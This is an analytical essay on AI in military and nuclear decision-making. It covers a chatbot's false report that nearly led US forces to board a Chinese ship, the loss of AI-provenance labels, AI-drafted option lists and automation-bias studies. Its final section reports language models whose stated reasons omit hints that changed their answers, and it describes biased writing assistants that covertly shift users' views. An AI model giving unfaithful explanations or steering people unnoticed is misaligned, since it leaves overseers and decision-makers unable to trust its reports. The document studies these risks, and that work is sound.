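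CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its use of classified intercepts points to a government system, unless the analyst pasted them in, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up the conclusion, whereas the CNN passage mentions only an inaccurate identification, which could equally be a misreading of an ambiguous manifest entry. Without knowing which model the analyst used, nobody can treat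 the case as evidence about the best models of 2026.

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The clearest official reaction came from Congress a few days later. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wanted the investigators to examine the ship case and the Minab strike, and to look for other serious failures the government had not disclosed. The senators relied on press reports and did not independently confirm the facts. Their letter differs slightly from Ynet's account. It states that the Pacific command distributed the false report,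 whereas Ynet reported only that the command supplied the data behind it. An inspector general with the analyst's chat history could probably settle most of these points.

The press coverage shows on a small scale how retelling changes provenance. CNN attributed the boarding preparations to two sources, and the airborne planes to one of those two and a third person. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributed the planes to "the two other sources", which makes four people in total. It also said the analyst discovered the AI's role, whereas CNN said officials did. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said CNN's "sources" had called the intelligence entirely false, although CNN had quoted only one. These three errors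 appeared within about two days, in articles that named CNN as their source, and two of them made the story look better supported than it was.

### Who could have known, and how long it took

The analyst knew that AI was involved because they had typed the question into the chatbot. They may not have known which intercepts or web pages the chatbot had relied on. That depends on what the chatbot displayed, which CNN's sources don't seem to have described. At the second step, when AI formatted the report, the analyst could still have added a line about the chatbot.

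After that, everyone else could learn of the AI's role only from a marking, a telephone call to the analyst or some oddity in the text. The published accounts do not mention a marking, and the officials learned about the AI only on closer examination, so either the report had no marking or they overlooked it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The commanders could have asked whether AI had produced it, but they had no particular reason to ask this of one report among many, and no common rule required them to. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but CNN, as cited by Schuler, reports that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

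Still, the officials did find out. The trace of AI remained with the analyst or on the analyst's computer, and people who looked for it could recover it.

Nobody outside seems to know what made them look, though the answer affects whether an AI label would have helped. They may have compared the claim about the cargo with other intelligence, found that it did not fit, and only then learned about the chatbot. In that case a label would have added little, because ordinary checking had already exposed the error. Or they may have learned about the chatbot first and doubted the claim for that reason, in which case a label on the first day might have led them to doubt it sooner. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), written two weeks after the story broke, said that CNN's report did not reveal how the error came to light.

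The accounts also leave out how long the discovery took. The military had time to plan an interception, ready a boarding party and launch aircraft, which must have taken hours and may have taken days. Three hours would be 36 times the five minutes left for questions in the earlier illustration of a 15-minute missile warning, and six times the full length of a 30-minute warning. Officials found the mistake only just in time, even though ships move slowly. At 15 knots, a ship takes a full day to cover 360 nautical miles, and officials can keep watching it while they check the paperwork.

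The case is therefore better evidence about the slow part of a nuclear crisis than about the final minutes, but it makes errors even in the slow part look easier to catch than they are. The report made a specific claim about one ship, and an armed operation depended on it, so officials had a strong reason to reread it before anyone climbed aboard. A paragraph suggesting that Beijing has lost patience goes into a briefing and affects how the president reads the next paragraph, but it may never lead to an action that requires somebody to check it. The public also hears mainly about errors that somebody caught. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

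### Four routes into a nuclear decision

The ship report's only connection to NC3 was the nature of the supposed cargo. Shanahan had described this kind of indirect influence in September 2025, months before the episode. He considered it "all but certain" that states would integrate AI into systems adjacent to their nuclear ones, and he described several ways that AI in those systems could affect a nuclear decision.

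The trace of AI can be lost when information from conventional forces and intelligence is used to assess a nuclear threat. A vision model like those in Project Maven could count an adversary's mobile launchers, even though it was not built to inform nuclear decisions. When that count enters an estimate of the adversary's nuclear readiness, it arrives as intelligence from the surveillance staff rather than as a model's output. The people who certify nuclear systems would have had no reason to examine the model.

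The output of chatbots and other generative tools can also reach planners without attribution. Shanahan thought these tools seemed distant from nuclear weapons but posed a more immediate and underestimated risk than other uses of AI. He wanted leaders to require disclosure at least when such tools contribute to the assessments behind nuclear options. The case of the Chinese ship closely fits his description, except that the resulting operation was conventional.

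Cascades are harder to trace because they involve several models. For example, a vision model might mistake five fuel trucks for launchers. A second model, which estimates readiness, takes the inflated count as an input and raises its estimate, and a third summarises that estimate for a briefing. A label saying that AI wrote the summary would be accurate, but it would direct attention to the wrong model, since the third may have summarised the estimate correctly. Shanahan also worries about emergent behaviour, meaning outcomes that arise from how components interact and that nobody programmed into any of them. If each model works as designed and the fault lies in how they feed one another, even a complete list of the models would not show where the fault is.

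His last concern is AI agents. In the ship case, a person handled the chatbot's answer before it reached the finished report. An agent could search the databases, choose the intercepts, and write and format the assessment, making several hand-offs before anyone read any of it. An official who telephoned afterwards might reach the person who started the agent, who would know the task but not the steps. In 2025 Shanahan called military adoption of agents highly likely. It has since begun, and the Pentagon has an agent-based planning tool.

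Shanahan bases his argument on how military systems connect rather than on recorded failures, so it establishes that these routes exist but not how often errors spread through them. The ship is a single documented case, and it involves only one of the routes. Cascades inside a nuclear command would be much harder for outsiders to learn about, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that they are rare.

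### How long a label survives

A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly small losses add up. Suppose an analyst does mark a claim as the work of AI, and that each later hand-off keeps the mark with probability 0.9. The six hand-offs might run from the chatbot's answer to the analyst's notes, then to a formatted report, a command's daily summary, a joint assessment, a briefing slide and finally the words spoken to the president. The chance that the label survives them all is:

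0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a report passes through six hand-offs, and each keeps the label showing that AI was used 90 per cent of the time, the label would reach the president only slightly more than half the time. For it to arrive 95 per cent of the time, each hand-off would have to keep it more than 99 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption.

A missing label is also poor evidence that no AI was involved. If half of all assessments draw on AI, and analysts label every one that does at the start and never label one that doesn't, then an assessment that arrives unlabelled still has a 32 per cent chance of containing AI's work. If nine in ten draw on AI, the chance is 81 per cent. The Pentagon is moving towards wider use of AI. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo, cited by CNN, on a strategy to give leading AI models to three million military and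 civilian personnel, at every level of classification.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the hand-offs are independent, but offices share software, templates and deadlines, so losses in different offices may be linked. If each hand-off has a 0.9 chance of keeping the label, the chance that it survives all six could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if all six use one system that either keeps a label throughout or drops it throughout. The chance falls to 0.4 if no label would be lost at more than one hand-off, because the six risks of 10 per cent then add up to 60 per cent.

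A shared system thus looks better for a single report, but it can be much more likely to remove the labels from a whole set. Suppose an assessment relies on ten reports that all began with labels. If every hand-off of every report is independent, the chance that all ten arrive unlabelled is about one in 2,000. That chance rises to one in ten if all ten pass through one system that drops all their labels together one time in ten. The officer would then see no labelled report that might prompt a question about the others.

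The average can also hide how much less likely a label is to survive in a crisis. Suppose staff keep a label at each hand-off with probability 0.95 on four days out of five and 0.7 on the fifth, when they are in a crisis and cutting everything they can from reports. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that the label survives six hand-offs is 74 per cent on the calm days and 12 per cent in the crisis.

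Finally, the calculation assumes that someone attached a label. In the ship case the analyst apparently never did, so it made no difference how careful the later offices were.

### Bad analysts before AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, found the ship story all too believable. But she told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". She said bad officers do not tell colleagues how uncertain their data is, or even ask where it came from. This is a fair objection to treating lost provenance as an AI problem, because summaries, templates and citations were removing the names of dubious informants long before chatbots existed.

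Schneider's answer is that AI makes it much easier for such an officer to be confident, and much harder to see where the data came from. Some evidence supports the first claim. Defense One (2026) describes a January study in which Wharton researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with users gave people a false sense of confidence. These findings concern chatbot users in general. They may apply less to intelligence analysts, who are trained to question sources, although the ship's analyst did not catch the error.

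A chatbot can keep a record of every question it was asked and every document it retrieved, which is more than an officer can provide for a hunch. AI could therefore, in principle, make it easier to trace where the information in a report came from, but this depends on whether the tool keeps that record and whether the analyst looks at it before passing the answer on.

A properly formatted report used to be weak evidence that a competent person had handled the material, because writing one took some training. Now AI can supply the format for anyone, including an analyst who has not understood the intelligence. An official who telephones that analyst may also learn less than before. An analyst who relied on a poor informant can at least name the informant, but one who trusted a chatbot that did not show its sources can admit to using it and still be unable to say which intercept the claim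 about the cargo came from.

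## How AI can shape the list of options

The president chooses from a list of military options that others have drawn up. Whoever draws up the list, whether a planner or a program, can steer the choice without overruling anyone or writing anything false. If an option is left out, tracing the source of every line in the briefing would not reveal the omission.

Suppose an adversary has destroyed an American warship with one nuclear weapon. The president receives a page with three options: conventional strikes on the base that fired the weapon, a single low-yield nuclear strike on that base, or a larger nuclear attack on the adversary's missile forces in the region. A planning program drafted the page, and an officer confirmed that US forces could carry out each option.

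The program could have steered the president by leaving an option out. Perhaps it scores plans by how much enemy equipment they destroy, and so dropped a cyberattack that would have disabled the adversary's remaining launchers for a day without destroying any of them. The order of the options matters too, because time is short. If the president has five minutes and each of three options takes two minutes to explain, the last one gets only one minute. A program that sorts options by how soon forces could act would put the fastest at the top, whatever its other merits.

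Framing is the choice of words for the same facts. "A limited response in kind" and "the first American nuclear attack since 1945" both accurately describe the low-yield strike, but they prompt different reactions. A default is what happens, or what is easiest, if nobody chooses otherwise. Under US policy, a software default should not be able to launch a weapon. But staff might prepare the program's recommended option first, and it could be the only one ready when the president decides.

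Estimated consequences may be the most powerful of these routes, because they look like facts. Suppose the list gives the conventional strikes an expected toll of 50,000 deaths. Suppose also that the low-yield nuclear strike would lead to two million deaths if the adversary retaliated with nuclear weapons and, for simplicity, none if it did not. A model that puts the chance of retaliation at 1 per cent would show an expected toll of 20,000, making the nuclear strike look like the more humane choice. At 10 per cent the toll would be 200,000, four times that of the conventional strikes. The ranking flips at 2.5 per cent, and there is no record of past nuclear exchanges that could show whether the true chance is above or below that figure.

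### Two presidents with the same page

Omission is the hardest of these to detect. Two presidents, Ames and Boyle, could face this crisis, receive identical pages, and both choose the low-yield strike. Ames had no better option, because the cyberattack would not have worked and the three options on the page were all that anyone could have offered. Boyle would have preferred the cyberattack, which would have worked, but the program had removed it.

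Nobody could tell the two pages apart, because advisers who questioned every option, confirmed the targets and recalculated the casualties would get the same answers for both presidents. Boyle would truthfully say that the choice was free. Measures of influence that compare a person's judgement before and after advice would not help either, since Boyle never received any advice about the cyberattack.

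Boyle could ask what else is possible, which works if someone on the call knows about the missing plan or can think of it. Any president can think of waiting a few hours without a planner's help, but a cyberattack that depends on a technical weakness in the launchers is much less likely to occur to anyone who has not studied them. Leaving out an option therefore probably does the most harm when the option is specialised.

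Several writers expect AI to narrow the list of options in practice. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus" that neglect creative solutions. Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that once AI begins to prioritise options, framing affects how people see a problem before they deliberate. They add that early use of AI in intelligence and surveillance has already narrowed the choices people think they have, but they offer no supporting case or measurement.

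### The Air Force experiments

The best public evidence on AI that drafts military options comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), though none of the published tasks were nuclear. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, held in Las Vegas over two weeks in April 2025, where participants had to build working software.

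The second test, that summer, was about matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched human crews at work and built tools to suit them. The Air Force then compared crews that had the tools with crews that did not. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while human operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

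Other accounts of the same experiment give much larger numbers. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times as many options as the human-only teams produced. According to the Pentagon, two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with about the same accuracy as people. These figures probably count different things. Some may include everything the software generated, and others only what it showed an operator.

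Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem, and reading 300 solutions at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about this kind of "firehose of information". Software could pick the best three, but a scoring rule would then discard 297 options before anyone saw them, and the president would have no more options than before.

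The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists among the problems planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their own, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says the software produced options in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

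The gap is large, but the comparison favours the software, partly because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, along with about 20 pages of new material to read beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

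However, these tools are more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so it would be unwise to assume that AI will stay slow or clumsy at this work. Other groups are building similar systems, such as the experimental COA-GPT, which *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines.

The 97 per cent figure is the share of listed options that would work, so it does not show whether the software steers its users by leaving out good options. A tool that offered one safe and obvious plan for every problem could score 100 per cent. The Department of War says that in one case in the second experiment, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A single algorithm might also keep a whole class of good options off the list.

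Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, was sceptical at first but came to find the tools useful. She said the AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from", and told Henley that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions". Starting from the AI's plan is a sensible way for a tired planner to work, but the planner then spends the available time improving that plan and may never look for a different one.

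### Epistemic capture and synthetic foresight

An officer who checks a list of options for gaps needs some idea of what a good list would contain, and AI could affect that idea too. In September 2026, Shanahan (2026) said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most advanced AI models increase automation bias and also introduce a more insidious risk, "epistemic capture". He said AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" could be among its most consequential risks to nuclear operations.

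Automation bias and capture seem to differ in where the mistake lies. An officer with automation bias accepts a machine's recommendation too readily, although what the officer already knows might have exposed the error. With capture, an officer who has spent six months reading machine-written assessments might check the program's list line by line and wrongly find it sensible, because those assessments shaped the knowledge and judgment the officer uses to check it. This could happen even to an officer who distrusts every recommendation on the screen.

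In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This is the opposite of automation bias and suggests that people do not always defer to machines under pressure. But the players were given explicit recommendations that they knew came from AI. People cannot examine AI's influence on a belief in the same way unless they first suspect that the belief came from AI.

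Academic work on nuclear crises uses the term "synthetic foresight" for one way such beliefs could form. It distinguishes between forecasting, which uses data to estimate how likely an event is, and foresight, which means imagining many possible futures to prepare for surprises. Generative AI can write detailed, vivid accounts of what an adversary intends and how a crisis might escalate. These accounts are imagined, but their polish and percentages can make them look like forecasts.

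Planners who repeatedly see an unlikely path to nuclear war in simulations may come to regard it as normal. They may also read an ambiguous move as hostile because it fits a simulated story. If they then raise the alert level, the adversary may do the same, which would appear to confirm the simulation.

Suppose a model simulates a naval confrontation near Taiwan 1,000 times and China uses a nuclear weapon in 300 of them. This result shows what the model's assumptions imply, not that the real probability is 30 per cent, and another 10,000 runs would provide no more information about China. Yet "30 per cent" could easily end up in the column of estimated consequences beside each option, where a president would have no reason to think it less reliable than a missile's flight time.

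The case for synthetic foresight is mostly theoretical. It draws on the psychology of judgement and on simulations in which language models escalated conflicts, and it illustrates the danger with fictional crises. Other scholars expect AI's detachment to help leaders see an adversary's point of view and find ways to de-escalate. Both effects are possible, depending on the tool and who uses it.

### Staffs have always shaped the list

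Human staffs shaped the list of options long before AI. Officials decide years ahead which kinds of strike to include among the prepared options. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its guidance on nuclear use to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the aim was to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". The association calls the same options "so-called 'limited'" ones. Both sides are framing the choice, and a future president may find a limited strike among the options because of a 2026 review that had nothing to do with AI.

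Presidents have always depended on other people's lists, and no list can include everything. If an AI program can only choose among plans prepared in advance, it cannot invent a reckless new strike in the final minutes, though it may still affect the order of the plans and their estimated consequences. AI could also improve the list. In the second DASH experiment, software offered ten options where people offered three. In a crisis, one of the seven extra options might be a cyberattack that a tired staff had overlooked.

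AI most changes the tailored part of the list, the options that STRATCOM adapts as a crisis develops. Planners can spend months debating a strike option prepared in advance, but a program can draft a new one in seconds, and that option may reach the president after only one officer has checked it. The same scoring rule may also affect every list on every shift, so the same omission could recur in all of them, whereas human planners differ in what they overlook.

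It also becomes harder to find someone who can explain why an option is missing. When a human staff rejects an option, somebody usually remembers it and knows why. If a program never generates an option, nobody can explain its absence, though options that the program generates and then discards could at least stay on file. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does little to help because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that gives commanders ranked courses of action.

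### A second list

People can check directly for options a program left out by drawing up their own list without it. They would need the same facts and guidance, and they should finish before they see the program's list. Staff can then ask why an option appears on only one list.

In DASH, people took 16 to 19 minutes over tactical problems, which gives a rough idea of how long a second list would take. Nuclear planners could save time by starting from the library, but they would have far graver consequences to weigh, so they might take more or less time. In the earlier illustration, a 30-minute missile warning left 20 minutes for the briefing, questions and decision. A second list that took 19 minutes would be ready with one minute left. A 15-minute warning left only five minutes, so the list would be ready 14 minutes too late. Starting the team at the first alert, before anyone had assessed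 the warning, would gain only five minutes in either case.

In a crisis that builds over two weeks, 19 minutes is very little time, and a staff could spend a whole day. But a difference between the lists does not show which one is better, and the humans may be the ones who missed an option. The planners may also have formed their view of the adversary from assessments that AI helped to write, in which case their list still depends partly on AI, even though they drafted it without the program. And a list from the third day of the crisis may be out of date by the tenth, when the adversary has moved its launchers and the program has drafted new options.

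## Whether people or the AI can report how much its advice counted

A president who wonders how much an AI program shaped a warning could ask the officer who passed it on, and the officer could put the same question to the program. Asking takes seconds, while drawing up a second list takes a quarter of an hour or more. The officer and the program would probably both give fluent answers.

A flawless account of the program's workings would show how it reached its own figure, but not how much that figure influenced the officer, because the program has no information about what the officer would have concluded alone. The officer is better placed to judge this, but can report only the influences they noticed.

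### An AI warning in a simulated crisis

The experiment closest to this situation is in Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they read 25 early-warning indicators, which ranged from "no abnormalities" to an abrupt near-silence in enemy communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which Burga had manipulated.

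After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcome every time. For the other, the AI failed once, giving an unreasonably high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

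Of the people whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so the threefold increase amounts to about eight more people launching. The difference is statistically significant, but with groups this small the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

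Four good results were also weak evidence that the AI was reliable. A machine that was right only half the time would get four in a row once in every 16 attempts. The AI's assessment also rested on the same 25 indicators that participants had, so it interpreted that information without adding to it. In a real command post, the program would probably have data that the officer had not seen, and the same deference might be sensible.

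If the group without AI is a guide, about three of the 11 would have launched anyway and about eight would not have. The launch rates measure only reliance on the AI, so they don't show who the eight were or whether they knew that it had changed their minds.

The participants were not nuclear officers, and 68 per cent reported no relevant expertise. Some 9 per cent had a military affiliation and 7 per cent knew about nuclear security. The result also depends on a single test crisis, and no group received the same assessment from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. Burga thinks the effect could be weaker in a real crisis, because leaders would take more care and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be stronger, because leaders would be under greater stress and might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four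 rounds.

### Human advisers, officers and time pressure

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) makes the missing comparison with a human adviser, using a simpler task. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw advice, sometimes wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They switched more often for the human when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when it described the adviser as still in training.

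People with a moderate background in AI had the highest predicted rate of switching after AI advice, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than chance. People who are that bad at a task lose little by taking advice. Some of the advice was correct, so participants who switched less often did not necessarily show better judgement.

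The best recent evidence on military personnel comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated to its reliability. This is encouraging because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, though the researchers say they cannot prove that the training made the difference. The cadets were also students identifying aircraft in an online survey, which is very different from a watch officer assessing a missile warning.

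Kahn and colleagues also point out that distrust of automation can be deadly. In their account of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. They also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. This fits Burga's result and suggests that officers are most at risk of following a bad warning when their system has been reliable.

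Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI advice somewhat. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the average weight that participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. At those weights, an officer who starts with an estimate of 20 per cent and sees a machine estimate of 80 per cent would end at 49 per cent without time pressure and 52 per cent with it. That difference is small unless a decision depends on whether the estimate passes 50 per cent.

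Other results point the opposite way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's when they had more time. Perhaps they used the time to think about the advice, which would make it harder to say whether the extra reliance was a mistake. A command also can't count on high stakes to make people more sceptical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but tended to defer more often to incorrect AI advice. The increase in deference was a trend rather than a firm finding, and no experiment comes near the stakes of a nuclear decision.

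The study of clinicians also cites a finding that, under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision responded faster than people who saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. A command short of time would therefore have a good reason to show the AI's estimate first. But then there would be no record of the officer's unaided estimate, which would make the AI's influence harder to measure.

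### What people can say about their own reasons

Without such a record, the president has to rely on the officer's account. Psychologists doubted such accounts long before AI. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied when asked that it had affected their choice. A list of military options also has an order, and a president who chose the last one might just as sincerely deny that the order mattered.

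People also report influences that did not exist. In another study by the same researchers, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, yet 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

An experiment on numerical estimates is closer to the officer's problem. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved, on average, in three psychology experiments. Some of the students first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. This strongly influenced their guesses in some cases and had no effect in others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. If an officer tells the president "I gave the machine's figure some weight", the figure may likewise have strongly influenced the officer's estimate or had no effect on it.

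Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than looking back at how they made it. People who had only read a description of the experiments gave much the same reasons as those who had taken part. On this theory, self-reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An officer who raised an estimate just after seeing "67 per cent" on a screen could probably name the cause, but one whose opinion of the adversary hardened over two weeks of machine-written briefings would have much more trouble.

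Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some gaps in the evidence. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish. The studies also do not rule out that people could sometimes report accurately. They might do so, for example, if someone alerted them to watch their own thinking as they decided.

Experiments with AI writing assistants test the less noticeable kind of influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early language model, set to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social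 media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of people whose assistant agreed with them, and 30 per cent of those whose assistant disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. About 34 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument. The assistant shifted the opinions expressed by people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as those of people who took four to six minutes.

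Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. The evidence is convincing that people often missed the model's slant, because the researchers knew which way they had set it. It is less certain that people missed the model's effect on their own views. If the assistant changed the survey answers of only about ten people in every hundred, many of those who said it had not affected them may have been right. An experiment that compares groups can show that some people were wrong about whether they were influenced, but not which ones.

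A larger study used newer tools and more contentious topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led it, says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already meet autocomplete suggestions in e-mail, online documents and social media. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part. Those who saw a biased assistant's suggestions moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters said the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. People remained susceptible even when a disclaimer like the one chatbots carry warned them that the AI can make mistakes.

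An intelligence analyst drafting an assessment with such a tool could reject every suggested sentence and still have their view changed by the suggestions. A record of the text the analyst accepted would then show no AI involvement.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the most direct test of whether people can rank influences on themselves, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 120 people arrays of moving dots and asked what percentage moved to the right. Each person worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one that was randomly wrong. Afterwards, people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them the most. In fact, the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

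This mistake is awkward for a command to deal with because it makes the officer's judgment look better than it was. Someone who looks back on a crisis will tend to remember being influenced by the machine's good advice and overlook the effect of the bad. The effects in the experiment were small, however. When the algorithm was off by 25 points, it left people off by fewer than three, and nothing was at stake in the task.

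Participants in that experiment gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, so they had absorbed its bias from earlier rounds rather than copied its answer. The same thing happened when Glickman and Sharot had people judge whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. People gave "sad" as their own first answer 50 per cent of the time before they worked with an AI biased towards "sad", and 61 per cent of the time by the end.

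That makes it less useful to record the officer's estimate before showing the machine's. Suppose an officer would have put the chance of attack at 20 per cent, but two weeks of AI-written assessments have already raised it to 50. The machine then gives 80, and the officer settles on 65. The record shows a move of 15 points and a weight of 0.5. Measured from 20, the move was 45 points and the weight 0.75, so two-thirds of the AI's effect came before the recording began.

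Participants in the face experiment were swayed more often by advice they believed came from an AI than by advice they believed came from a person. When they believed an AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 32 per cent of the time, whether the advice really came from an AI or from other people. When they believed a person disagreed, they changed it 11 per cent of the time if that was true and 17 per cent if the advice really came from an AI. In the aircraft experiment, by contrast, people preferred a well-trained human. Participants in the face experiment had heard only that the AI had been trained for the task and that the people were other participants, so the reputation of the source may matter more than whether it is a machine.

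Someone's confidence in a judgment is a poor sign that they reached it independently of the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people who were more confident when working alone tended to rely less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. An officer who tells the president "I'm sure" could therefore have relied on the AI a little or a lot.

### What the program's stated reasons are worth

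Researchers can run the same case through a program again with one thing changed, which they cannot do with an officer. Most tests of whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drove its answer, depend on this. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint caused the change, and the researcher can check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

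Burga's thesis included an early version of this test. When GPT-3.5 took the place of the human participants, it launched in none of ten runs without the AI warning and in nine of ten with it. In five of those nine, its explanation did not give the warning as a reason and instead described the indicators as high-risk. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

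Newer models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 an Anthropic study found that this reasoning also often omitted the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and several kinds of hint. Across the 10,276 answers that a hint changed, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

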